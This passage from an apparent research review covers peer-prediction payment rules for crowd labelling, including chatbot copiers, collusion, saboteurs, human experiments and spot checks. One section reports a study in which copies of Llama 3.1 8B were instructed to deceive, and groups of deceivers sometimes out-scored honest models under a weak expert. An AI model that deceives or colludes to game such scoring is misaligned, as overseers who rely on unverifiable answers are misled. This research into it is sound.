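| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Conditioning helps a little on the comments and a lot on the preferences. The methods differ even more in the worst cases. In the least favourable tenth of the preference runs, the AUC was at most 0.77 with conditioning, 0.43 for Correlated Agreement and 0.41 for Dawid–Skene. An AUC below 0.5 means that a method tends to rank cheaters above honest workers. Dawid–Skene assumes that workers make errors independently, so it can mistake a group of copiers for the most reliable workers.

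The largest gain came in the one case where the condition failed, probably because at most a fifth of the simulated crowd copied. A copier's peer was therefore usually a person or some other kind of cheater, so the high correlation between two copiers had little effect on the scores.

Across the 20 combinations of four kinds of judgement and five chatbots, the conditioned rule had the highest average AUC in 13 and tied for it in two. Dawid–Skene did better on the preferences when the copiers used GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.91) or Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model (0.97 against 0.93), probably because these copiers disagreed with people often enough to stand out anyway. But the conditioned rule had the best worst-case result. Its lowest average was 0.78, while every other method fell to 0.68 or less at least once.

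Chatbot labels for half of the tasks were enough for the method to beat ordinary Correlated Agreement in all but one of the cases tested, and labels for a fifth were sometimes enough. A requester who doesn't know which chatbot the workers use can calculate each worker's score against several candidates and keep the lowest. This should penalise copiers, who should do badly against at least one candidate, while leaving honest workers with reasonably good scores. It also worked well in a simulation where each copier picked one of two chatbots at random.

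This evidence is about detection. The simulated copiers copied everything and could not react to the payment rule. Some of the "honest" workers may also have been cheating, which would make the methods look worse than they are.

### Better chatbots

The chatbots in these tests all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are harder to tell from people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers worked from the same written instructions. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers substantially less often. The models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts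 the researchers disagreed on.

Whether copies blend in depends on the task. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human rater at a time with a chatbot and measured whether agreement within the group changed. They showed that the swap made no meaningful difference for film ratings, but could not show this for judgements from PolitiFact, a site that checks political claims.

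Neither study measured how much people still agree with each other once the requester knows the chatbot's label, which is what matters for the conditioned rule. The running example suggests that this agreement will shrink as chatbots improve. Two honest workers score 0.157 when the requester's chatbot labels are right 68% of the time, but would score only 0.034 if the labels were right 95% of the time. The requester would then have to pay between four and five times as much per point to give the same incentive.

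The condition can fail before that. In the example, two copies score 0.077 because the chatbot changes its answer 5% of the time, and its accuracy does not affect this score. Once the chatbot's usual answers are right more than about 92% of the time, honest workers score less than copiers. This would not happen if the chatbot always gave the same answer, because the requester's labels would then match the copies exactly.

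At that point, a requester who only wants accurate labels could stop paying the crowd and use the chatbot directly. The problem is more serious when the requester wants human opinions, such as which answer people prefer. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for such tasks, and for others where human experts set the standard. They warn that if chatbots become much better than people at finding the truth, the agreement that remains between people may reflect shared mistakes, and the rule would then reward those mistakes.

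### Groups that agree in advance

Workers who copy the same chatbot coordinate without having met. Friends can also collude deliberately. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) study such groups under Miller and colleagues' forecast scoring. They assume that members agree on a plan before seeing the task, for instance because the time limit is too short to talk afterwards. They prove that no group up to a certain size can gain by deviating from honesty, but larger groups can. This size limit depends on the number of workers, the prior and the scoring rule.

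In the earlier example of forecast scoring, 80% of photographs are harmless and workers are 80% accurate. If 100 workers label each photograph, 14 who agree always to say H earn slightly less than they would by honest work, while 15 earn slightly more, not counting the effort they save. If the requester pays only just enough to make looking worthwhile, even two workers gain by agreeing always to say H.

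The multi-task rules pay nothing for a constant answer, but a group can still be paid without doing the work if its members agree on a random label for each photograph. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with half of the photographs harmless, 37 colluders out of 100 workers would earn more this way than by honest work. They would have to organise a way to recognise each photograph and look up its label, which workers sharing a chatbot would not need to do.

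Dong, Li and Wang (2021) point out in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* that if everyone colludes, it cannot be detected from the reports alone, because a crowd that shares a list of random labels looks like a crowd of very accurate workers. They propose a payment system that learns by trial and error and can buy a costly but trustworthy check on the workers when the right payment is uncertain.

### Workers who want to do damage

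Some people may want to spoil the labels whatever they are paid, for example to promote their own product or harm a rival's. A payment rule can't persuade them to label honestly. At best, it can stop them from ruining everyone else's incentives.

Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, consider a crowd in which a fraction α of the workers are saboteurs, who can share what they have seen and report anything they like. The other workers want to earn as much as possible. The simplest approach is to pay Ana according to how strongly her labels are related to those of a random peer. Because that peer is sometimes a saboteur, her incentives can be off by as much as about 4α, however many tasks she does. With 10% saboteurs, that is 0.4 points, more than twice the 0.18 points an honest worker earns in the example.

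To reduce this error, Schoenebeck and colleagues turn the problem into a known statistical problem called robust learning from batches. The requester pairs Ana with each other worker on a separate set of tasks, so each peer supplies one batch of paired labels. Ana's labels are related to those of every honest peer in the same way, so most batches follow a common pattern. Saboteurs can fill their own batches with anything but cannot change the others. An algorithm by Qiao and Valiant recovers the common pattern despite the bad batches, with an error proportional to α divided by the square root of the batch size. The requester pays Ana according to that pattern.

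With enough workers and tasks, honest work is then strictly better than guessing, and it is as good as any other strategy up to an error that shrinks towards zero. But the proof with Qiao and Valiant's algorithm allows at most one saboteur in 900 workers, and at that level the simple approach already has an error of less than 0.005. The result is useful because it reduces the payment problem to a learning problem, so the payment rule can tolerate as many saboteurs as the best available learning algorithm can. The result also assumes that all honest workers are alike, and the payment rule does not identify or punish the saboteurs.

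Low-effort workers who copy one chatbot could count as saboteurs in this model, since saboteurs can report anything. But the model's limit of one saboteur in 900 is far too low to cover the copying that Zhang and colleagues simulated.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) presents a method that tolerates many more bad workers but needs some help from the requester. The requester wants to pick out the best items from a large collection using ratings from a crowd. Only a share α of the raters need be reliable, and α can be well below half. The rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. After the crowd has finished, the requester personally rates a small number of items.

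Each rater sees only a few items, so two raters will rarely have rated the same ones. The method therefore first estimates which items each rater would put at the top, limiting how many different patterns of taste the crowd can have. Reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking, so they form one large group with nearly the same list. If 20% of the raters are reliable, at most five separate groups can be that large. The manager then compares each group's list with their own ratings and keeps the list that fits best.

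The manager's own ratings are essential when most raters are unreliable. Without them, a group of saboteurs as large as the reliable group could copy its pattern of ratings exactly but with the items shuffled, praising a bad item wherever the reliable raters praise a good one. Both groups would be equally consistent, so the manager couldn't tell from the ratings which one to trust.

Let β be the share of items the manager wants to select, and ε the loss in average quality that the manager will accept. The required work grows roughly in proportion to

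1 / (β · α³ · ε⁴) ratings for each rater

1 / (β · ε²) ratings for the manager

with a further logarithmic factor for the manager. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, if there are as many items as raters. A manager with a million items needs no more personal ratings than one with ten thousand.

The number of ratings per worker can still be very large. If half of the raters are reliable and the manager wants the top 10% of items with a loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first formula gives 800,000 before any constant factor. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of ratings required per worker can probably be reduced, but that the manager's share is already close to the minimum.

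The method selects good items but does not set anyone's pay, so it gives raters no reason to become reliable. A large group of raters who copied one chatbot would appear as another group with a common list. The manager would keep that list if the chatbot judged the items well, and reject it if a better list were available.

### A test with language models as the workers

Peer prediction can also score the answers of language models when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried this in January with questions from 85 subject areas. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns more the more its answer improves the prediction:

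score = log Pr(B's answer | A's answer) − log Pr(B's answer)

In one experiment, four copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model answered the questions, and the researchers instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. The outcome depended on which model served as the expert. With Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as the participants, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but deceivers scored better when there were two or three of them.

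With SmolLM-360M, an expert about twenty times smaller than the participants, honest answers still scored better when two of the four participants deceived. With three deceivers, the results varied between subjects. Even then, a deceiver would usually have scored higher if it alone had switched to honesty.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that misleading answers do more harm to a weak expert's predictions because the expert cannot work out the answer itself and so relies more on what it reads. Their theorems cover the case where one participant deceives and the others are honest, and the paper leaves protection against colluding groups as an open problem.

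## What have experiments with people found?

The proofs in the earlier sections assume that workers understand the payment rule and choose whatever pays them best. Real people may misunderstand the rule, or may be honest even when lying pays more. Researchers have tested several peer-prediction payments on people, but many of these experiments tested honesty rather than effort, because the participants already knew the answer and only had to decide whether to report it.

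### A game with free information

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues describe the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction rule. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk to play a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, the group visits one of two types of house, with equal probability. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but one gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown, truthfully or not, which kind it was. The clown pays the players according to how their claims compare.

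Groups of three or four people stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they could see the payment table and a summary of each other's past claims. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. The instructions stressed that any claim was acceptable, because Mechanical Turk workers often expect punishment for misreporting. The main experiment had 1,988 players.

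The researchers tried four payment rules of the kind that Jurca and Faltings designed. Honesty is an equilibrium under all four, but the rules differ in how much a group can earn by ignoring the sweets:

| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Groups in an uninformative equilibrium at the end | Groups in the honest equilibrium at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
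| Three players, agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Three players, agreeing on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, anyone can gain by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, 11% on random claims | None |
| Four players, a unanimous claim pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

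Gao and colleagues could see each player's sweets and claims but not the strategy behind them, so they estimated the strategies with a hidden Markov model. In this kind of statistical model, each player follows one of a few unseen strategies in each round and sometimes switches. Fitting the model means finding the strategies and switches that best explain the claims. A simpler method, searching for groups whose claims matched an equilibrium until the end of the game, gave almost the same results.

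Under the first rule, only 8% of groups began by agreeing on M&M's. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming them during the game. The second rule is output agreement, so the payments gave players no reason to prefer one sweet to the other. Many groups still settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of sweets). Some players said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately.

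The two rules for four players mostly prevented unanimous claims, but they did not make people honest. Under the rule that makes unanimity unstable, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. Under the other rule, players averaged $0.57, more than an honest group would earn. That rule pays best when three players claim M&M's and one claims gummy bears. By the end, 26% of players always claimed M&M's, and a group with one such player and three honest ones would average about $0.56.

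Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players under three of the four peer-prediction rules. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play.

### Does the game tell us about shirking?

The players saw their sweet on the screen, so an honest player did no more work than a dishonest one, whereas a labeller has to examine the photograph first. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, argues that using information that takes no effort to get heavily favours flat pay in this comparison. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than the alternatives.

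This objection explains why flat pay did so well, but it gives little reason to expect that peer prediction would have done better. If the players had needed to work for their information, they could have avoided that work and still earned more by agreeing to report M&M's. When information takes effort to get, both flat pay and an uninformative equilibrium are worse for the requester.

A better reason for caution is that players had the same partners for at least 20 rounds, which gave them time to notice what the others were doing and join in. A requester can choose a new peer for every task and keep peers' answers hidden, and Gao and colleagues suggest testing random rematching. But their players could not communicate, whereas Mechanical Turk workers often discuss tasks on forums.

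The people on flat pay also had no partners and saw nobody else's claims, so some of their honesty may have come from having no one to imitate rather than from the pay.

The result applies most directly to rules that score one task at a time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, players who always reported M&M's would have earned nothing on average.

### Grading and rating

Radanovic and colleagues tested their Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer, on work that required effort. Students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded each other's answers to three programming quizzes for bonus points. The students had the correct solutions, and the researchers measured accuracy against the teaching assistants' grades. Three groups of students rotated through three payments: a fixed bonus, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum.

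On the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the payments. The researchers then raised the number to ten for the third quiz:

| Payment | Students | Incorrect grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.9% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.5% |
| Fixed bonus | 14 | 12.0% |

If the payments made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the Peer Truth Serum and output agreement would occur by luck about 3% of the time, and a gap as large as the one with the fixed bonus 5% of the time. Four solutions per student may have been too few to reveal a difference on the earlier quizzes. But with so few students and several comparisons, the third result could easily be luck.

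The experiment also rewarded effort less strongly than the theory recommends. Radanovic and colleagues raised every score so that nobody could lose points, which meant a student who guessed could still expect about half the maximum bonus.

Output agreement did no better than the fixed bonus here, but it has worked well on at least one other task. Radanovic and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved accuracy more than a bonus based on known answers did. Output agreement may have worked because workers who skipped the counting had no obvious number to agree on.

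In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared many incentive schemes for workers classifying a website's content. Radanovic and colleagues report that schemes based on agreement between workers performed best. According to Lehmann, workers who were told that truthful answers would maximise their pay under the Bayesian Truth Serum were also significantly more accurate than workers paid by a proper scoring rule. The task took effort, so the result is relevant to labelling. But Gao and colleagues point out that the treatment included a description of the Bayesian Truth Serum, and this description may have influenced workers more than the payments did.

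A 2020 test involving Correlated Agreement was less encouraging. Mandal and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to forecast events under four schemes, one of which combined Correlated Agreement with pay for accuracy. Lehmann reports that accuracy did not differ significantly between the schemes and that every group did worse than random guessing. The participants probably knew too little about the events for any payment to make much difference. The researchers also scored them against forecasts from a separate tournament that paid for accuracy, so the participants could not have shirked together.

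### Effort that people could skip

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, recorded directly whether people chose to make an effort. They recruited 210 American students through Prolific and showed them ten pairs of virtual boxes. Each box held 100 yellow and blue balls, and a virtual coin toss decided which box in each pair was the "actual" box. Before picking a box, participants could earn a look at one random ball from the actual box by counting the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones, or they could skip the counting and guess.

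Everyone started with £3.25, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three payment schemes. The first group kept the £3.25 whatever they did. The second gained 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third bet on their peers' choices.

Peer betting pays people when their answer is more popular than expected. In one pair of boxes, the left box had more than 60 yellow balls and the right box had more than 40 blue ones. Together they held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls, so the expected shares of participants choosing the left and right boxes were 60% and 40%. If 82% of the other participants chose the left box, anyone who chose it gained 22p and anyone who chose the right box lost 22p.

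Seeing a yellow ball makes it more likely that the left box is the actual one, and therefore that over 60% of the others will see yellow and choose the left box. Choosing the left box loses money if only 55% of people choose it, so the rule does not simply reward joining the majority.

Many people counted the zeros even for a flat fee. Participants paid for accuracy were 23 percentage points more likely to count than those paid a flat fee, and participants who bet on their peers were 16 points more likely. Peer betting produced about two thirds of the extra effort that accuracy pay did, without using the right answers. This ratio is approximate because the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 13 to 33 points for accuracy pay and from 5 to 27 for peer betting.

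This is good evidence that comparing people with their peers can motivate effort. Once participants had seen a ball, they usually chose the box it pointed to, whichever payment they were offered. So the main effect of peer betting was to make people look, which is what a requester of labels needs.

The reward for looking was small. In the example above, suppose a participant thinks the left box probably has 80 yellow balls and the right box 60 blue ones. If everyone looks, a ball's colour indicates the correct box 70% of the time. A correct pick earns 20p and a wrong one loses 20p, so counting the zeros is worth 8p on average.

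Participants worked alone and saw nobody else's choices, so they could not coordinate as the players in the Halloween game did. Peer betting would be vulnerable to such coordination. The rule cancels all bets when everyone gives the same answer, but if 99% of people chose the left box in the example, each of those people would gain 39p.

A 2021 forecasting experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann describes in detail, also involved real effort. The researchers assigned 1,284 Prolific participants to a flat fee, pay for accuracy or "reciprocal scoring". Under reciprocal scoring, participants would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of highly skilled forecasters. Both incentives produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the flat fee and did not differ significantly from each other. The reciprocal-scoring group also spent as much time and consulted as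 many sources as the group paid for accuracy.

However, the skilled forecasters were a fixed reference team, and the researchers paid them for accuracy, so participants could expect good forecasts to score well even if all the other participants guessed. This resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's suggestion of adding trusted workers, except that here every comparison, not only a few, used a trusted worker.

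### Honesty about what people already know

In an experiment in India, farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would help determine cash prizes. Roth and Rigol (2016) found in *Paying for the Truth* that farmers who were not paid for accuracy lied in favour of family and friends. Paying for accuracy improved the reports, and they were similarly accurate whether the researchers checked them later or scored them against other farmers' reports.

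One of the peer-based payments was the robust Bayesian Truth Serum. Roth and Rigol modelled the farmers' beliefs to estimate what different answers would earn, and found that honest answers maximised the farmers' expected gain. This is encouraging because the farmers had a real motive to lie, unlike the players in the Halloween game. But they were reporting on people they knew, so the experiment mainly tested whether payment could overcome favouritism. A labeller who guesses usually has no one to favour and wants to avoid the work.

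Baillon and colleagues also tried peer betting on questions whose answers they could not check. In October and November 2020, 642 students in the UK said whether they had recently been in situations that broke Covid guidance, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. The expected share for each answer came from the previous week's survey. People who bet on their peers were more likely to admit to a given situation than people on a flat fee, by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 points in the second. Showing the previous week's figures without the betting had no significant effect.

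The admissions may be more honest, but some participants may have bet that admissions would rise. The first week's expected shares came from a survey with flat pay, so anyone who thought that betting would encourage people to admit more could have made money by answering "true" regardless of what they remembered. The second week's expected shares came from people who had also been betting, which removes much of this advantage. The effect persisted, but only when the statements were about situations that had occurred "at least once". When the researchers changed this to "at least twice", the payments made no clear difference.

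### Telling people that honesty pays

In most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers tell participants that truthful answers will earn them the most, but don't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that such experiments mostly test whether people believe the message. By 2024 the method had a better record than any of the payment rules themselves, and Lehmann concluded that it improved accuracy slightly but reliably.

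Some of the effects were large. In 2013, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised. Some of the items were invented, and people who read the message claimed to recognise fewer of these. Even when the researchers paid people for every item they claimed to know, the message removed almost all of the resulting exaggeration.

They also asked people what share of their earnings they would give to charity. People who really had to give up the money donated 44%. Those who answered hypothetically said 77%, or 47% if they had read the message first.

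One of their experiments gives weak evidence about the effect of the scores alone. Participants received no message about honesty but saw their Bayesian Truth Serum score after every question, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. In a 2017 experiment by Frank and colleagues, participants earned more for reporting heads or high dice rolls. Most of the improvement in honesty came from the message, and showing running scores added little.

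A larger recent test found the opposite of what its designers expected. In *Does Truth Pay?*, whose plan reviewers had approved in advance, Neville and Williams (2025) recruited 877 people through Prolific and asked how far they agreed with ten sensitive statements about social groups, men and older people. Two of the three groups of participants read that an algorithm would measure their truthfulness and that the top half would earn a 50p bonus in each part of the survey. One of these two groups received its first bonus halfway through, to make the promise more believable. The third group had no truthfulness bonus.

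Neville and Williams predicted that honest people would admit to more of the unpopular views. Instead, the groups with the Bayesian Truth Serum averaged 23.1 and 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25.0 for the control group. Paying the first bonus early made no significant difference.

The payment did not necessarily make people lie. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but Neville and Williams say that they themselves may also have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, a young sample may find it easy to agree that younger people are more productive, and participants who thought harder may have rejected the claim. However, response times showed no consistent sign of extra thought. A 2022 registered report by Schoenegger and Verheyen had also failed to confirm an earlier positive result, so the message now looks less reliable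 than it did in Lehmann's review.

For labelling, the main lesson of these surveys is to be cautious about relying on a promise. Labelling takes more work than answering a survey question about personal opinions, because a labeller has to look at a new item each time.

### What participants knew about the rules

The experiments also differ in how much they told people about their pay:

| Experiment | Did finding the answer take effort? | What participants learned about the payment |
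|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sweets | No | The full payment table |
| Radanovic and colleagues, peer grading | Yes | The basic features, with an example and a test question |
| Baillon and colleagues, boxes | Yes, but people could skip it | The full rule, with an example and quiz questions |
| Karger and colleagues, forecasts | Yes | The general idea, with examples |
| Neville and Williams, sensitive opinions | Little | That truthful answers would score higher |

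Participants seem to have understood the rule well in the two experiments that gave it to them in full. In the Halloween game, 79% of those who attempted the quiz passed, and nobody could play without passing. In the box experiment, all but four of the 210 participants answered the final quiz question correctly. Lehmann doubts whether the students in the grading experiment understood the Peer Truth Serum, even though they saw its basic features. The same doubt applies to a 2023 study by Timko and colleagues, which used a version of the Peer Truth Serum with online workers and found a small but significant improvement in the workers' answers about themselves.

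A payment rule that people understand can motivate them, as peer betting did, but it can also show them how to earn money without being honest. Hiding the formula makes it harder to exploit but requires people to trust the requester. That trust may not last, because honesty maximises pay under these rules only if enough other people are honest too. Lehmann cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which honesty would not have maximised participants' expected pay. Someone who labels for months has much more time to notice such a problem than someone who answers one survey.

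None of these experiments deliberately varied the share of peers who shirked, so they do not show how much shirking it takes to make effort not worthwhile. Baillon and colleagues' model predicts that if some people skip the effort and choose each answer as often as expected, they pull the final shares of answers back towards the expected ones, and the reward for looking falls in proportion to their share of the group. In the example with the boxes, counting the zeros would be worth 8p if everyone else looked, 4p if half did and less than 1p if one in ten did.

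The participants who skipped the counting chose the left box about as often as the model predicts. But people paid a flat fee regardless of their choices did the same when they skipped it, so this may be a habit rather than a response to the betting. A more direct test would tell participants how many of their peers had looked, vary that number between groups, and record how many people still counted the zeros.

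## Is it better to check some answers directly?

Researchers designed peer prediction for requesters who have no answer key. But most requesters can get the right answers to some of their tasks, for example by asking an expert, and can pay workers based only on their accuracy on those tasks.

### How many answers must the requester check?

Suppose the requester checks each of Ana's answers with probability s and pays her β if it matches the trusted answer. She doesn't know in advance which answers the requester will check. If the two labels are equally common, she expects to earn sβp by looking and sβ/2 by guessing, so looking pays if

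s · β · (p − 1/2) ≥ c

With 80% accuracy, a β of 50 cents and 3 cents' worth of effort, s must be at least 20%. The formula doesn't depend on the rest of the crowd, so Ana has the same reason to look even if everyone else is guessing. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, her peers would have to put effort into at least a third of their answers.

Only the product of s and β matters, so the requester can check fewer answers if the prizes are larger. For a million photographs, a 20% rate requires 200,000 trusted labels, but with a β of $10, a 1% rate is enough and requires 10,000. Ana still averages 8 cents per photograph, but she now earns $10 on fewer than one photograph in a hundred and nothing on the rest. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) compares this to ticket inspections on public transport, where rare checks require high fines, and points out that many requesters cannot or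 do not want to pay such large rewards.

Still, large prizes for rare checks can be cheaper than large payments for agreement. In the earlier example with 2% trusted workers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needed a β of $8.33 and then paid honest workers an average of $1.50 per photograph. A requester who knows which workers are trusted could pay the same $8.33 only when an answer matches a trusted worker's. This would give Ana the same incentive but cost about 11 cents per photograph.

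Experts also make mistakes. If an expert's answer is right with probability t, the gain from looking is multiplied by 2t − 1. With experts who are right 90% of the time, the required checking rate rises from 20% to 25%.

Skewed labels are a bigger problem. If most photographs are harmless, Ana can match most trusted answers by always saying H, so the term p − 1/2 becomes p − h. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use a reward for checked answers that avoids this. Like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, it deducts a point when Ana's label for one photograph matches the trusted label for a different one. Looking then earns an average of 2(2p − 1)h(1 − h) points per check, and guessing earns zero. With the same accuracy, β and cost of effort as before, the requester must check these shares of the answers:

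| Harmless photographs | Paying for any match | Paying for matches beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 60% | 24% |
| 80% | No rate is enough | 31% |
| 90% | No rate is enough | 56% |
| 95% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough at 50 cents |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's objection that checking is wasteful at scale is strongest for gold tasks mixed into every worker's batch, because the requester pays for labels it already has. Goel and Faltings add that each worker needs several gold tasks, or luck will decide the pay. They also note that workers can learn to recognise gold tasks that the requester reuses.

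Having an expert check ordinary tasks avoids some of this waste. The expert's label is new information, and one label is enough to check all five workers who labelled the same photograph. But the number of checks still grows with the size of the job, unless β grows too.

### Does peer prediction reduce the need for checks?

Gao, a co-author of the Halloween experiment, and two colleagues argue that checking some answers directly and scoring the rest against peers can make matters worse.

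In their model, workers can get two kinds of information about each item. Someone grading an essay, for example, can read it carefully or glance at its length, formatting and spelling. Glancing takes little effort, but in the 2016 version of the model it gives every worker the same signal, which is unrelated to the essay's quality.

Gao and colleagues first prove that payments based only on workers' reports cannot guarantee that honest work is the best equilibrium for everyone. They consider "universal" rules, which the requester can use without knowing how the workers' signals are related. Under such a rule, workers might report either of two kinds of signal, and one kind will pay at least as well as the other. If the better-paid kind is the one that takes less effort, workers do better by reporting it, and the requester cannot detect this from the reports.

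They then compare two ways of using checks. In both, the requester checks each answer against a trusted one with some probability and rewards agreement. The simple scheme gives a fixed reward for unchecked answers, while the hybrid scores them with a peer-prediction rule.

The main theorem assumes that if workers didn't mind making an effort and the requester checked nothing, reporting the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that pays every worker at least as much as honesty. Under this condition, the simple scheme needs no more checking than the hybrid and gives a stronger guarantee. It makes honesty each worker's best choice whatever the others do, while the hybrid makes honesty only the best equilibrium for everyone.

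The reason is that the hybrid's checks must make up for more than the cost of effort. Let G be the extra amount that looking earns on a checked answer, and D the extra amount that the peer-prediction rule pays a crowd for sharing the cheap signal instead of working honestly. The simple scheme needs s ≥ c/G. For honest work to pay better than the cheap signal in the hybrid, the requester needs

s · G ≥ c + (1 − s) · D

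which gives

s ≥ (c + D) / (G + D)

This is never less than c/G when D is zero or more, as long as looking would be worthwhile if the requester checked everything.

Suppose half of the photographs are harmless, and the low-effort signal amounts to a coin toss that all workers can see. If the hybrid uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for peer prediction and pays 50 cents a point, honest workers earn 9 cents per unchecked photograph, while workers who report the shared coin toss earn 25 cents. D is therefore 16 cents, and G is 15 cents. The simple scheme requires checking 20% of the answers, and the hybrid requires checking at least 61%. Reducing the peer-prediction payments would lower the hybrid's rate towards 20%, but not below it.

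Gao and colleagues show that the condition holds for every universal rule they knew of, assuming that the low-effort signal takes each value equally often and that the checks reward matches beyond chance. These rules include output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Correlated Agreement and an early Peer Truth Serum. They also include the robust Bayesian Truth Serum and similar rules that ask for predictions, if a correct prediction made with full certainty earns the same for every label.

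The list leaves out Miller and colleagues' method and Jurca and Faltings' rule, which require the requester to know more about the workers' signals, and the original Bayesian Truth Serum, which needs an unlimited number of workers. The determinant rule came later, but it also pays workers more when they all report the same coin toss than when they do honest but imperfect work.

The journal version is *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019). In a 2020 summary of it, the same three researchers allow the low-effort signal to carry some information about quality, though less than careful work does. They also answer the objection that students in a large class might not agree on which superficial feature to use, by arguing that several features combined can lead students to similar estimates without discussion.

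Gao and colleagues do not try to minimise what the requester pays, because they have in mind rewards such as grades or virtual points. They also assume that the chance of a check does not depend on the reports, but suggest that varying it with the reports might catch uninformative crowds more efficiently. They used the simple scheme for peer grading in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

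### Replies to the argument

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, give three reasons why the theorem may understate how well peer prediction can work. First, it assumes that a worker's pay is the sum of separate payments for each task, although other ways of turning scores into pay can motivate workers at lower cost. Second, it fixes the reward for a checked answer, although a larger reward would allow fewer checks. Third, it assumes that workers who make no effort all see the same easily observed signal.

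The second point doesn't help peer prediction much, because larger rewards also let the simple scheme work with fewer checks. It matters mainly if the requester cannot offer large prizes. The third point is more important. If low-effort workers guess independently, they earn nothing under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and the theorem's condition fails. But workers who copy the same chatbot share a signal that takes little effort to obtain. Xu and colleagues accept that the argument remains a strong criticism where such signals exist. Their example is people who rate chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound rather than whether they are true.

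Xu and colleagues also mention a 2018 rule by Kong and Schoenebeck that is meant to use low-effort signals. It pays careful workers for correctly predicting what careless workers will say, and assumes that anyone who has looked carefully also knows what a quick glance would suggest.

The theorem also requires the hybrid to make honesty the best of all equilibria, which is a demanding standard. If Ana's peers already work honestly, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays her 9 cents for 3 cents' worth of effort without any checks, while the simple scheme still needs to check 20% of her answers. So peer prediction reduces the number of checks needed if the crowd will stay honest, but increases it if the crowd might switch to a shared low-effort signal.

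### Passing trust from worker to worker

Goel and Faltings give gold tasks to only a few workers and use those workers to judge the others. The first workers each label some gold tasks and some new ones. The requester measures their accuracy on the gold tasks, then uses their labels for the new tasks as a reference for the next group. The process continues until the requester has enough labels.

Suppose half of the photographs are harmless and the requester already knows that Ben's reports are right 80% of the time on both kinds. A photograph that Ben labels H is then harmless with probability 80%, and one that he labels L is harmless with probability 20%. Ana says H on 68% of the photographs that Ben labels H and on 32% of those that he labels L. If a1 is her chance of saying H on harmless photographs and a0 her chance of saying H on objectionable ones, then

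0.8·a1 + 0.2·a0 = 0.68

0.2·a1 + 0.8·a0 = 0.32

The solution is a1 = 0.8 and a0 = 0.2, so Ana's J is 0.6. With two labels, she earns β times her J for the whole batch. A guesser earns zero on average, and someone who reverses every label loses money. If the batch has 60 photographs and each takes 3 cents' worth of effort, β must be more than $3 for Ana's pay to exceed the cost of her effort.

Ben's effort does not change Ana's expected pay. If he had guessed on half the photographs, the two percentages would be 59% and 41%, but the requester would also know that he was less accurate, and the equations would give the same J for Ana. The requester can use anyone's labels as a reference as long as they carry some information about the truth. Unlike Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with a few trusted workers, this rule does not need a higher β when trusted workers are rare.

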